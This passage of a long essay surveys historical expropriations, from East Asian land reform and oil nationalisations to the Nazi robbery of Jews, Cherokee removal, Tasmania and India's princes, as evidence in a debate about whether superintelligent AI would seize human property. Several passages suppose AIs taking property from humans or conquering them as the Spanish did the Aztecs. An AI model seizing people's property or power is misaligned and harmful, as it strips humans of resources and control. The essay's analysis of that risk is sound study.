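The Bolsheviks attacked almost every kind of owner at once. A state that took property from one group and protected everyone else's might avoid the general alarm that Assadi expects, and with it most of the damage. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took land from their landlords in roughly this way after the Second World War, and all three then grew faster than almost any country had before.

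### Three land reforms

In 1945 tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's farmland, and many paid about half their rice as rent. The Japanese government offered to break up holdings above five hectares, which would have spared most landlords. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the American occupation, insisted on going further. Under a law of October 1946, landlords who lived elsewhere had to sell the state all the land they rented out, and those who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of it. The state bought nearly two million hectares, about a third of the country's farmland, and sold most of it to the tenants. South Korea and Taiwan followed with similar reforms within seven years.

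| | Japan, from 1946 | South Korea, from 1950 | Taiwan, from 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a landlord could keep | About 1 hectare of let land, if he lived in the village | Up to 3 hectares, if he farmed it himself | About 3 hectares of average rice land, or 6 of dry land |
| Price | About 40 times an official rental value, for rice land | 1.5 times the yearly harvest | 2.5 times the yearly harvest |
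| Payment | Mostly 30-year bonds in yen | Five-year bonds, counted in rice but paid in cash | 70% in ten-year bonds tied to crops, 30% in company shares |
| What eroded it | Inflation | War, late payment and a low official rice price | A low price from the start, and shares that many sold cheaply |

Japanese landlords lost most of the value of their compensation to inflation. The law tied the price of land to 1945 values, and wholesale prices rose about sixtyfold in the next four years. The sociologist Ronald Dore calculated that the price of a tenth of a hectare would have bought more than 3,000 packets of cigarettes in 1939 but only 13 in 1948. Some landlords sued, but in 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that the compensation had been just. Parliament voted them a further payment in 1965, when the governing party depended on rural votes.

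South Korea counted its bonds in rice, which should have preserved their value, but the Korean War broke out in June 1950, just as the reform was getting under way. The government paid late and converted the rice into cash at an official price far below the market price. Many landlords who had fled the fighting sold their bonds for a fraction of face value to buy food. Some buyers then used the cheap bonds to pay for factories that the state had taken over from the Japanese.

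Taiwan's bonds suffered less from inflation, but the price was low to begin with. According to *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024), rents averaged about 57% of the crop in 1948, and a 1949 law capped them at 37.5%. On a field that yielded 100 sacks of rice a year, the landlord's income therefore fell from about 57 sacks a year to 37.5 before the state took any land. In 1953 he had to sell the field for 250 sacks. If the state repaid the bonds in equal yearly instalments at 4% interest, he received about 21.6 sacks a year for ten years, plus shares with a face value of 75 sacks. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this package was worth about 208 sacks, whereas the capped rent would have been worth 375 and the old rent nearly 570.

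Many of these landlords were not rich. Kim and Wang point out that some 87,000 joint owners, many of them relatives, gave up nearly 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 hectares that changed hands under the 1953 law. That is an average of little more than a hectare each.

Kim and Wang cite research showing that families already prominent before the war, rather than compensated landlords, dominated the boards of the companies whose shares the state had handed out. Some former landlords no doubt did well. Taiwan Today, a government publication, went further in the 1960s and reported that most had become merchants and industrialists. It quoted one, Hung Yuan, who had sold 30 hectares, set up a shop and found textiles more profitable than land.

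### Why the landlords could not resist

Japan's landlords faced an occupying army. In Korea, the communist North had taken landlords' fields without payment in 1946 and given them away, and politicians in the South feared what tenants there would do if they got no land.

Taiwan's rulers were Chinese Nationalists who had just lost the mainland to the Communists. Their leaders believed this was largely because they had lost the peasants' support. The Nationalists had crushed an uprising of Taiwanese in 1947, killing thousands, and they governed under martial law. American aid paid for much of their land reform. When they hesitated to give up land they had taken from Japanese sugar companies, the American adviser Wolf Ladejinsky appealed to their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, and they agreed to sell it to tenants.

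The political scientist Michael Albertus argues that dictators redistribute land when the landowners are their rivals rather than their supporters. Taiwan fits this well. The Nationalists had come from mainland China, so few of the estates they broke up belonged to their own supporters. The farmers who got the land gave them support they badly needed.

### What happened to the rice

Taiwan's rice yields rose by more than 40% between 1950 and 1961, and for decades many economists gave land reform much of the credit. Kim and Wang tested this with records from about 250 townships. Townships that redistributed more land already differed in other ways, such as how many factories they had, so comparing them directly with the rest would mislead. Kim and Wang therefore compared townships that had a lot of land in holdings of 3 to 5 hectares, just above the 3-hectare ceiling, with townships that had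 more in holdings of 2 to 3 hectares, just below it.

Kim and Wang found that breaking up the private estates had no measurable effect on rice yields. They studied the sale of the former Japanese land separately. Farmers there had been tied to growing cane for the sugar company, and after the sale many planted a second crop of rice instead. This raised yields by about 6% in an average township, which accounts for at most a sixth of the increase. Kim and Wang think fertiliser and better seed probably mattered more. Fertiliser use per hectare nearly doubled, and one new variety yielded 10–20% more in trials.

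These results support land reform less than its admirers hoped, but they suggest that a state can take land without reducing harvests. Yields did not fall when the landlords lost their fields, because the tenants already did the farming. As with the French districts, a local comparison would miss a loss of confidence that affected the whole country, but Taiwan's economy grew by more than 7% a year over the period, so any such loss must have been mild.

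Reform may have done more for output where tenants paid a share of the crop than where they paid a fixed rent. A tenant who hands over half of each extra sack has less reason to grow it, which economists call Marshallian inefficiency. Tenants in Taiwan usually paid a fixed quantity, so they already kept anything extra they grew. Kim and Lee (2025) argue that South Korea's reform eased Marshallian inefficiency, and they link the reform to more education in later generations. *Land Reform and Structural Transformation*, a thesis that covers all three countries, finds that reform also had lasting benefits for their wider economies.

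### Oil and the obsolescing bargain

An oil company contributes more than a landlord does, at least at first. The economist Raymond Vernon, who coined the term "obsolescing bargain", described how that advantage fades in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

Suppose an oil company would have to spend $100 million to find and develop an oilfield, which would then produce oil worth $30 million a year and cost $5 million a year to run. Before anyone has drilled, nobody knows whether the oil is there, and the company could spend its money in another country. The state therefore offers good terms, such as a tax of only $5 million a year, which would leave the company $20 million a year.

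Once the oil is flowing, the company cannot get its $100 million back by leaving. It will stay as long as it earns more than its running costs, so the state can raise the tax from $5 million to nearly $25 million without losing the oil. The risk of finding no oil has also passed, and a 20% return now looks like plunder to people who never saw the company's dry wells elsewhere. When local engineers can run the field and sell the oil themselves, the state no longer needs the company.

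*Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2022) gives a modern example of this hold-up problem. Shell had invested heavily in Sakhalin-2, a huge gas project in Russia's far east. In December 2006, when energy prices were high, the Russian government pressured Shell into giving up control, officially for environmental reasons.

### Mexico, Iran and the 1970s

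Mexico had reached the last stage of Vernon's bargain by 1938. Foreign oil companies had been moving new investment to Venezuela since the 1920s, and Mexican workers knew how to run the wells. When the companies refused to pay a wage award that the Supreme Court had upheld, President Lázaro Cárdenas seized their property. The companies organised a boycott, so Mexico sold oil to Germany, Italy and Japan. Output fell by nearly a fifth in the first year but regained most of that by 1940.

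The American companies wanted payment for the oil still in the ground, which Mexico said had always belonged to the nation. By then the United States was preparing for war and cared more about good relations with Mexico than about getting Standard Oil a good price. A joint commission settled the main American claims in 1942 for about $24 million plus interest, a small fraction of what the companies had asked.

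Iran fared much worse when it nationalised a British company's oilfields in 1951. It had workers who could run the wells, but the large Western companies still controlled most of the tankers and customers. They refused Iranian oil and pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and Iran's output fell by over 90%. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and foreign companies returned the next year.

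That leverage had largely gone by the 1970s. Oil was scarce, smaller companies were eager to buy it, and producing countries had their own trained engineers. Algeria, Libya, Iraq, Kuwait and Venezuela took over most of their oil industries within a few years. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980 and kept them on as customers and paid advisers.

### Counting the seizures

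The oil seizures were part of a much larger wave. Decker and Bucheli distinguish three waves of government takeovers of foreign firms, the largest in the 1960s and 1970s. Stephen Kobrin, who studies international business, built the standard count. He defined one act of expropriation as the forced takeover of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Taking 233 tea estates can therefore count as a single act, just like taking one giant copper company.

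Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985, using Kobrin's data for 79 developing countries. Of the over 300 governments that held power in those countries during the period, just 28 committed 374 of the acts, or more than 62%. The count doesn't measure the value of what was seized, and a US government report, GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, found it virtually impossible to get complete figures even for American losses.

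In a summary for VoxEU, the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin report 73 oil nationalisations between 1960 and 2002, most of them in the 1970s. A government was more likely to nationalise when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when few institutions could check the country's leaders. Both patterns held within individual countries over time. Mahdavi (2014) found similar patterns in the creation of national oil companies.

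The earlier example of the ruler and the rich estates shows why the oil price matters. He left the estates alone because seizing them would have gained him 100 but cost him 200 in the long run. If seizing an oil company would also cost him 200, but a price spike raises this year's gain to 300, he seizes it. The spike adds little to his loss, because most of the loss comes in later years, when he expects the price to be normal again.

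Instead of seizing a foreign oil company, a ruler could agree with it in advance to tax it more heavily when the oil price is high, and so keep its skills. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin think such deals often fail because the government is both a party to the contract and the only one that can enforce it. They accept that foreign companies ran the fields better and that seizures reduced output and national income. Governments seized the fields anyway because the gain was large and immediate.

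Kennedy gives politics more weight than this kind of calculation. Of the 28 governments he studied, 19 had come to power through coups, revolutions or violent struggles for independence, and most ruled former colonies. New leaders who thought the old regime illegitimate felt no duty to honour its contracts. He compares Salvador Allende's Chile, where foreign firms dominated copper, with Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil under leaders who were also drawn to state ownership. In those three countries, foreigners no longer controlled, or had never controlled, the most sensitive resources, and the governments did not seize firms across the whole economy.

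The two explanations are hard to separate statistically because all countries face the same oil price in a given year, and the ideas spread in the 1970s, when prices were high. Kennedy notes that governments also copied one another. But the timing of later oil seizures favours the price explanation. They nearly stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and returned when prices rose after 2000, long after most colonies had become independent.

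Kobrin suggested that seizures also became rarer because by 1976 governments had already taken most of the mines and oilfields, had learned to regulate foreign firms, and needed foreign capital. FREE Policy Briefs reports that oil firms began "backloading" their contracts once expropriation became a real possibility. Backloading generally means leaving more of the rewards for later years, so that a state that breaks the deal early forfeits them.

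### The robbery of Germany's Jews

Nazi Germany had courts, land registries and one of the most advanced economies in the world, and it used them to strip Jews, who were 0.8% of the population, of everything they owned. In 1933 Jews owned roughly 100,000 businesses. No general law ordered them to sell for the next five years, but boycotts, threats and the loss of customers and credit had pushed well over half of the owners to sell or close by the spring of 1938.

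The state then completed the seizures by decree. In April 1938 it required Jews with more than 5,000 marks in property to register all of it. After the pogrom that November it barred them from running shops and workshops and fined them collectively a billion marks. In December it let officials appoint trustees who could sell a business without the owner's agreement. Notaries and registrars recorded these transfers like any others, so the buyers held valid title under German law.

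A Jewish owner with a shop worth 100,000 marks might get 60,000 from a buyer who knew that he had to sell. The collective fine eventually took a quarter of a person's registered wealth, and a tax on emigrants took another quarter, which would leave him about 30,000 marks in a blocked account. By mid-1938 emigrants lost about 90% of such money when they changed it into foreign currency, so he would leave with the equivalent of 3,000 marks. In November 1941 the state confiscated the remaining property of Jews living abroad, and it counted as living abroad those it had deported across the border and was by then murdering.

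### What German companies lost

Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, measured how much the persecution harmed large German companies. They identified the senior managers of all 655 German firms listed on the Berlin stock exchange. People of Jewish origin held about 16% of these posts in 1932 and practically none by 1938. Many of the posts they held in 1932 were at firms such as BMW and Siemens that nobody thought of as Jewish.

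The researchers compared firms by how many Jewish managers they had in 1932. They used that year because a firm in trouble might dismiss managers sooner, which would confuse cause and effect. The average firm with any Jewish managers lost 22% of its leadership. After 1933 its share price was about 10% lower than that of firms with none, and the gap remained in July 1943. Its dividends fell by about 7.5%, and its annual return on assets fell by 4.1 percentage points.

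Share prices fell at firms that lost Jewish managers who had made up a large part of their university-educated leadership or provided many of their links to other companies. They did not fall significantly at firms where Jewish managers had accounted for less than a fifth of each. Jewish managers had sat on about five other company boards on average, compared with two for other managers, and their firms could not adequately replace them.

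Huber and colleagues also followed listed companies that the public regarded as Jewish, often because a Jewish family had founded them. These companies' share prices began to fall in 1935, were lowest in 1939 and had fully recovered by 1943, by which time non-Jews had taken over all of the companies. The study also found that the losses from dismissing managers were similar in firms without large Jewish shareholders. The evidence covers only large companies, and wartime share prices were not entirely free, but it suggests that losing skilled people did lasting damage to a company, while a change of owner did little.

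The dismissals destroyed stock market value equal to about 1.8% of a year's national income. This large loss did not deter the government. Arms spending alone rose from under 1 billion marks in 1932 to 30 billion in 1939, and the regime would have accepted a far larger loss to pursue its hatred of Jews.

Most other German owners kept investing. The economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner have shown that private firms could still largely choose their own projects and could even refuse government contracts. Their owners knew that the state was selecting its victims by ancestry, so they did not expect to be next. A few lost their property anyway. The aircraft maker Hugo Junkers had to hand over his patents and most of his company in 1933, and the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen, who had financed the Nazis, lost his fortune after he broke with them and fled in 1939.

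After the war the Western Allies ordered the return of property that survivors or heirs could identify, and the registries' careful records sometimes helped them prove a claim. Most people with claims to property in the Soviet zone had to wait until 1990.

### Secure factories in a Mexican revolution

Most of Mexico's factory owners, by contrast, kept their factories through a decade of civil war and under a new constitution that treated private property as a privilege. Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer try to explain why in *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003).

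*It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business* (Wasserman, 2005) reviews a book that starts from a familiar problem, that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. Porfirio Díaz, who ruled Mexico for most of the years from 1876 to 1911, had no independent courts to make his promises believable. According to the review, he protected a select group of owners instead of everyone, and gave powerful men a share of those owners' profits. An 1897 law let each state governor award a single bank charter, which went to the governor's allies.

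Suppose a cotton mill earns 100 a year behind a high tariff and pays 20 of it to a governor who sits on its board. If Díaz seizes the mill, the governor loses 20 a year, and he has armed men he could use against Díaz. Díaz therefore has a reason to keep his word to the mill's owners even if he does not care about them. The governor has less reason to take the mill for himself if he could not run it as profitably.

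The system broke down when the civil war intensified in 1913. The faction that eventually won closed two-thirds of the banks and took the coin reserves of several important ones. A bank's silver was an easy target because an army could spend it without the banker's help. Factories were harder to use this way. According to the book's chapter *Industry*, the turmoil had little effect on the size, ownership or productivity growth of manufacturing, except between 1914 and 1917.

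After the war, trade unions replaced the governors as enforcers. Manufacturers got tariffs, workers got higher wages and job security, and presidents got the unions' help in rigged elections and against armed rebels. A president who turned on the manufacturers would have hurt the unions that kept him in power. The bankers recovered too, partly by lending to politicians. President Plutarco Elías Calles was among those who borrowed heavily from the new central bank. Foreign creditors had no such allies, and Mexico stopped paying them.

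This explains how property can be safe in a country without the rule of law, but only for some people. The tariffs raised the price of cloth for customers, and villagers who had lost their land under Díaz had nobody to enforce their claims.

The protection also lasted only as long as the protectors kept their power. Large landowners had bought safety in the 1920s by sharing their income with revolutionary generals. Cárdenas sent Calles into exile in 1936, brought the generals under control and built his own following among peasants. During his presidency he gave out some 18 million hectares, much of it from large estates, and in 1938 he seized the foreign-owned oil industry. He left most Mexican factories with their owners.

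### When taking from one group is expensive

Like Taiwan's government, Uganda's took from a small, easily identified group and told everyone else that they would benefit. Huber and colleagues cite an estimate that people of Asian origin were less than 1% of Uganda's population and owned 90% of its businesses. In August 1972 the dictator Idi Amin ordered them to leave within 90 days. His government gave many of their shops and factories to soldiers and allies, some of whom sold the stock and did not know how to order more. Sugar output, which had depended on two Asian family firms, fell by more than 90% over the following decade.

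The obvious difference is that Taiwan's tenants could already farm without their landlords, while few Ugandans had been allowed or able to learn how to run a sugar factory. Borretti's claim that states will be able to seize property without damaging the economy holds only if AI makes every owner as unnecessary to production as those landlords were. The East Asian evidence supports him about owners who only collect rent, and the recovery of Germany's formerly Jewish companies suggests the same.

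It also mattered whether other owners felt safe. Taiwan's law set a ceiling in hectares and gave buyers a title, so a shopkeeper or a farmer with one hectare could see that he was safe. Amin's soldiers also robbed and killed Ugandans who were not Asian, and nobody could tell where the seizures would stop. The general alarm that Assadi describes therefore seems to follow when a seizure has no clear limit. When the limit is clear, other owners may carry on as before, even if the rule that picks out the victims is as vicious as Germany's.

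From the late 1980s Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, invited the expelled families back and began to return their property. The Madhvani and Mehta families, who had owned the two big sugar estates, came back and rebuilt them.

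## What happened to peoples outside the stronger side's legal system

Taiwan's landlords and Germany's Jews held their property under the law of the state that took it. The peoples whom Europeans colonised had their own rules about land, which the colonisers could choose whether to respect. Lermen warns that a superintelligent AI would treat human property as the Spanish treated Aztec gold. Assadi answers that conquerors seldom took everything. He thinks the worst exceptions either were bad policy for the conqueror or involved an enormous gap in ability.

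Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who stressed that he was no historian, concluded in a 2020 post that a small force with a modest lead in technology and cunning can occasionally defeat a far larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and ruled it two years later. Francisco Pizarro took on the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannon than he did. Readers objected that smallpox was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that it reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had been there and fled, and that it struck Cortés's native allies too.

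He may well be right about how fast power can change hands, but conquest only settles who rules. People who lose a war can still own fields afterwards. In Mexico, what the conquered peoples kept depended heavily on what the Spanish wanted from them.

### Who kept property under Spain

By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors, many of them from Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long fought the Aztecs. Its lords later sent delegations to Spain to claim their reward. The Crown promised never to grant Tlaxcala to a private Spaniard as an *encomienda*, a right to the tribute and labour of particular villages. It also left local government to a council of Tlaxcalan nobles. But the Tlaxcalans still had to send the Crown maize every year, and Spanish ranchers moved onto their land despite royal orders. Kokotajlo is right that Spain broke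 its treaties with its native allies, but Assadi is also right that Tlaxcala kept some of its lands.

Assadi's other Mexican example is the Aztec royal family. In 1526 Cortés granted Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the town of Tacuba, with more than a thousand tribute-paying households. Another branch of the family moved to Spain and became counts and later dukes, and Mexican governments kept paying some of the heirs a pension until the 1930s. Assadi said in his AXRP interview that people already obeyed the old rulers, so keeping them made the country easier to run. But Isabel's case is poor evidence about how ordinary owners fared, because her income came from a Spanish grant and other conquered people had to pay it.

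Ordinary villagers suffered forced labour and epidemics that killed most of the population. Many villages still kept common land, because Spain relied on their tribute and did not want them to starve or leave. From the 1590s a special court in Mexico City, funded by a small levy on native households, heard their complaints. Spanish estates nevertheless took a good deal of village land. Many villages lost much of the rest after 1856, when the independent Mexican republic ordered them to divide their common holdings into private plots.

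Assadi tells a similar story about the Mongols in northern China. Some wanted to kill the population and turn the land into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. His argument worked because the farmers produced things the Mongols wanted, and it could not have saved people who produced nothing.

### From purchase to treaty in North America

English colonists mostly wanted the land itself and had less use for its inhabitants' labour. Even so, they bought a great deal of it. The law professor Stuart Banner, in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), argues that neither free consent nor simple conquest describes what happened. The balance of power decided the outcome, and as white power grew, whites also came to write the rules of sale. Oberly (2006), reviewing the book, finds three legal phases in it:

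| Period | What English or American law recognised | Who could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1763 | Full native ownership | Individual colonists as well as governments |
| 1763 to about 1815 | A tribe's right to sell as a political body | The Crown, and later the United States |
| From 1823 | A right to occupy land, without owning it | The United States |

The early settlers bought land because they were too weak to take it and because France competed with England for native allies. Native sellers drove hard bargains. By the 1760s a colonial dealer was complaining that they had grown "so cunning and tenacious of their property" that he had to overpay (quoted in Foner's 2006 review of Banner).

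In 1763 George III barred private purchases of native land and reserved the right to buy it for the Crown. The rule was partly meant to stop fraud, but it also left native sellers with a single buyer. If a tribe would sell a tract for £1,000 and speculators would pay up to £5,000, competition among several speculators should push the price close to £5,000, whereas a lone buyer could get the land for little more than £1,000. The change also gave landowners less reason to defend native property, because a settler whose deed came from the Crown no longer needed to prove that a tribe had owned his farm before him.

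Independence made native peoples' position much worse. London had tried to avoid frontier wars, but the new governments answered to voters who wanted land. Grubb, an economist, writes that the public and the founders also expected to pay off the Revolution's debts with western land. At first the United States claimed that tribes which had sided with Britain had forfeited their land. This led to expensive fighting, and by the 1790s the government had gone back to buying land, now through treaties. One member of Congress calculated that winning the tribes' goodwill would cost much less than paying men to destroy them.

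That supports Assadi's belief that the cost of seizure restrains the strong. But Foner, a historian, thinks Banner makes the sales look too peaceful. Banner writes, without giving figures, that Americans obtained much more land by purchase than by conquest. Foner points to the treaty that transferred most of Ohio to the United States for a fee, after an American army had defeated the tribes there in 1794. In 1814 Andrew Jackson made the defeated Creeks give up much of Georgia and Alabama. Such a treaty had the form of a sale, but the sellers had just lost a war and could not refuse.

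### Two rulings from the same judge

In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), two white claimants disputed land in Illinois, and no native nation was a party to the case. One side traced its title to private purchases from the Piankeshaw people in the 1770s, while William M'Intosh had bought from the United States. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh. He held that European discovery had given the discovering nation, and now the United States, the sole right to acquire native land. Native peoples could live on the land but could sell it only to that government. Marshall openly based this rule on conquest, writing that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny."

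Nine years later, in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall's Supreme Court ruled in favour of the Cherokee, holding that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The Cherokee had done much of what American officials asked of them. They had a written constitution, a newspaper and commercial farms, and the richest of them owned slaves. Georgia had nevertheless declared its own laws in force on Cherokee land and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in its courts. It had also required white residents of Cherokee land to hold a state licence, and had sentenced the missionary Samuel Worcester to four years' hard labour for living there without one.

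The Cherokee had won in the stronger side's highest court, but Georgia ignored the ruling, and Jackson, by then president, did not try to enforce it. The state had already arranged a lottery to distribute Cherokee farms among its white citizens.

### The removal of the Cherokee

The Indian Removal Act of 1830, which passed the House of Representatives by 102 votes to 97, let the president offer eastern tribes land beyond the Mississippi in a legally voluntary exchange for their own. Jenkins and Gray (2023) describe the treaties that followed as shady and often corrupt, and say they met little resistance in the Senate. In December 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed away the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The elected leadership had not authorised the treaty, and a petition against it carried more than 15,000 names, but the Senate approved it with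 one vote to spare.

In 1838 soldiers drove Cherokees from their houses into camps, and about 16,000 went west. Many died of disease, exposure and hunger. The usual estimate is 4,000 deaths, but *The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) estimates considerably fewer. It finds that the largest economic loss to the Cherokee was the value of land for which they received no payment, followed by the harvests they lost because of the move.

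### Was removal irrational?

Assadi calls removal a mistake even from the American point of view. He contrasts it with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of teaching tribes to farm intensively, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest. Assadi says Jackson abandoned this policy out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep settlers out. Removal gave tribes further west good reason to distrust any American promise, which made later wars worse.

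The contrast between the presidents is too sharp. Cherokees and their neighbours had already been farming for centuries when Jefferson offered to teach them to farm. In 1803 he privately recommended letting influential natives run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay them off. Assadi himself describes the plan as a "semi-coerced sale" and considers it economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. Under his preferred policy, native owners would still have lost about nine-tenths of their land.

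Removal cost more than 40 times the original estimate and took a fifth of the federal budget in 1837 and 1838, according to an exhibit on the history website Bunk. The Seminoles of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842, and some 1,500 American soldiers died. Gregg and Wishart calculate that American taxpayers bore roughly 44% of the total social cost of removing the Cherokee. The *Cherokee Phoenix*, the Cherokee Nation's newspaper, warned readers about the expense as early as 1828. It used an official's estimate of $494,750 for moving the Chickasaws to calculate what moving 13,000 Cherokees would cost on the same terms.

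The government recovered money by selling the land. A blogger for the Josephy Library recalls from the historian Claudio Saunt's book that spending and land revenue were both in the $70 millions, with revenue slightly ahead, but a recollection is weak evidence. The private gains were clearly large. *Financing Dispossession* (Saunt, 2019) shows that American cotton, which dominated the world market for five decades, grew on land that had belonged to native farmers only months or years earlier. Mississippi and Alabama soon had more millionaires per head than any other state.

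Some of that cotton would have grown anyway, on native farms or on land that tribes sold under Jefferson's policy. Nobody has shown that the country came out ahead, so Assadi may be right about the nation. But the people who pressed for removal gained from it even if the country did not. Georgia's lottery winners received farms for a small fee, while taxpayers in Maine helped pay for the soldiers. This resembles the earlier example of a group of AIs that keeps everything it takes and bears only part of the damage.

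The wider alarm that Assadi expects is hard to find among white owners. Northern financiers invested in the confiscated land, evidently without fearing that the government would take their own property next. An interview with Lee and Saunt describes removal as an investment vehicle. Western tribes also kept negotiating, and the United States signed well over a hundred more treaties before it ended the practice in 1871. Tribes that distrusted the government usually had no other buyer for their land and little chance of winning a war.

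The close vote in the House suggests that removal was not inevitable. Saunt thinks a coalition of opponents of slavery, of federal spending and of Jackson could plausibly have stopped it. Assadi grants that property rights would offer little protection against an AI that regarded humans the way Jackson regarded Native Americans.

### Individual title as a way of losing land

By the 1880s most tribes lived on reservations they held in common. Reformers who saw themselves as friends of the tribes wanted to give each family its own farm. The General Allotment Act of 1887, known as the Dawes Act, offered 160 acres to each head of a family and smaller plots to others. The government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it and had to pay tax on it.

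Suppose 500 families, each with two parents and two children, held a reservation of a million acres. They would receive 160 acres for each head of family and 40 for each child, or 120,000 acres in all. The remaining 880,000 would count as "surplus", which the government could buy from the tribe and open to settlers. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could do this without the tribe's consent, even where a treaty required that consent.

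Many families then lost their plots as well. Some sold because they needed cash, and others fell behind on taxes or signed papers they could not read. From 1906 officials could end the trust early for anyone they judged competent, which allowed more land to be sold. Native holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress stopped allotment. The Cherokee were exempt at first, but an 1898 law broke up their western land too.

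English cottagers often lost by enclosure because they had no written title, whereas on the reservations, receiving individual titles made people's land easier to take. *Reuniting the Three Sisters*, an article on native farming, adds that the Act divided people who had farmed together by giving separate plots to nuclear families, which were not the basic unit of native communities.

Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, estimated how much land tribes lost in what is now the contiguous United States. They used treaties, court records, government archives and tribes' own maps to list the counties where each tribe had once lived, then compared those areas with the tribal lands that federal or state governments recognise today. Tribal land had shrunk by 93.9%, or by 98.9% if land shared by several tribes is counted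 once for each tribe. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land. The rest hold areas averaging 2.6% of their former size, and these are less likely than their former lands to lie over oil and gas.

These percentages are approximate. If a tribe lived in part of a county, the method counts the whole county, which can exaggerate the tribe's former territory, but the historical records also omit some tribes and places. The modern areas include parts of Oklahoma where outsiders now own most of the land, so the loss of actual ownership may be greater than the comparison suggests. None of these problems would change the finding that native nations lost nearly all their land.

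### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that served the conqueror's interests. By his account, the islanders had lost much of their technology during about 10,000 years of isolation and had no authorities Europeans could negotiate with. A brief colonial war killed most of the islanders, and the rest died out in exile.

Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when British settlement began in 1803. In the 1820s the colonial government granted much of their best hunting land to sheep farmers, and the Black War followed. The historian Nicholas Clements describes Aboriginal warriors raiding farms by day and colonists attacking Aboriginal camps at night, when they could find them by their fires. The war killed more than 200 colonists and probably at least 600 Aboriginal people. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 men in a line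 across the settled districts to drive the remaining bands into a peninsula, but they captured only two people.

The claim that nobody could negotiate is much weaker. Between 1830 and 1834 George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, travelled among the surviving groups with Aboriginal envoys and persuaded most of them to stop fighting. In January 1832 the remaining 26 people of two of the most feared nations walked into Hobart and met Governor Arthur. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they believed they had reached an agreement, and that Robinson had led them to expect they would return to their own country. Arthur later called the British failure to make a treaty at the start a "fatal error".

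The government sent them to Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland. About 200 people lived at the settlement there in total, but only 47 remained when it was abandoned in 1847. Assadi says the reasons for the deaths are still not fully understood. Historians mostly blame chest infections, made worse by damp housing, poor food and bad water. In 1846 eight of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they were free people who had given up their land under an agreement and kept their side of it.

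Assadi also describes Aboriginal Tasmanians as basically extinct, which is wrong. Many living Aboriginal Tasmanians descend from women who lived with sealers on the islands of the strait, and others from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island in 1834. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. As Assadi mentions, some individuals' ancestry is disputed, but this does not put the community's existence in doubt. Since 1995 the state has returned several pieces of land, including the site of the Flinders Island settlement.

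The British officially regarded Aboriginal Tasmanians as subjects of the Crown, protected by its law. But people who could not take a Christian oath could not give evidence. The courts had several Aboriginal men hanged, but convicted no colonist of murdering an Aboriginal person.

### The Indian princes, to the end

British India is a better example for Assadi's argument. At independence in 1947, more than 500 princes still ruled about two-fifths of the subcontinent under British supervision. Between 1848 and 1856 Britain had annexed several states, some because a ruler had died without a natural heir and others for alleged misgovernment. Much of northern India rebelled in 1857, but most princes stayed loyal or neutral, and some supplied troops to the British. The following year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and Britain largely stopped annexing their states. This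 fits Assadi's argument well, since Britain had seen that further seizures might provoke revolt and that friendly rulers were useful.

Independent India needed the princes too, though only briefly. Its leaders wanted hundreds of separate territories to join the new country without civil war. Rulers who gave up their states in return kept their private property and received a tax-free yearly income called a privy purse. Under a common formula, a prince received 15% of the first 100,000 rupees of his state's annual revenue, 10% of the next 400,000 and 7.5% of anything above that, up to a limit. A prince whose state had taken in a million rupees got 92,500 a year. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed these payments.

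The Indian army invaded Hyderabad in September 1948, after its ruler had refused to join India. Assadi says that India expropriated the royal house that year. The ruler did lose power over his state, but he received a purse of five million rupees a year and remained one of the richest people in the world.

By the late 1960s India's princes had handed over their territories and armies and had little left to withhold. Some had also begun to win elections against the governing party. In 1970 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi tried to amend the constitution to abolish the privy purses, the payments it guaranteed to the princes, but the amendment fell short by a fraction of a vote in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes by order, and the Supreme Court ruled the order illegal. Gandhi won a large majority at the election of March 1971. In December Parliament amended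 the constitution to end the guarantee and the payments without compensation.

The princes' bargain was an obsolescing bargain, like those the oil companies had made, and it lasted little more than twenty years. The princes still did far better than the Cherokee. They kept palaces, jewels and land, though they later lost some of this to taxes and limits on landholding, and several families turned their palaces into hotels.

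### Carvalho's comparison

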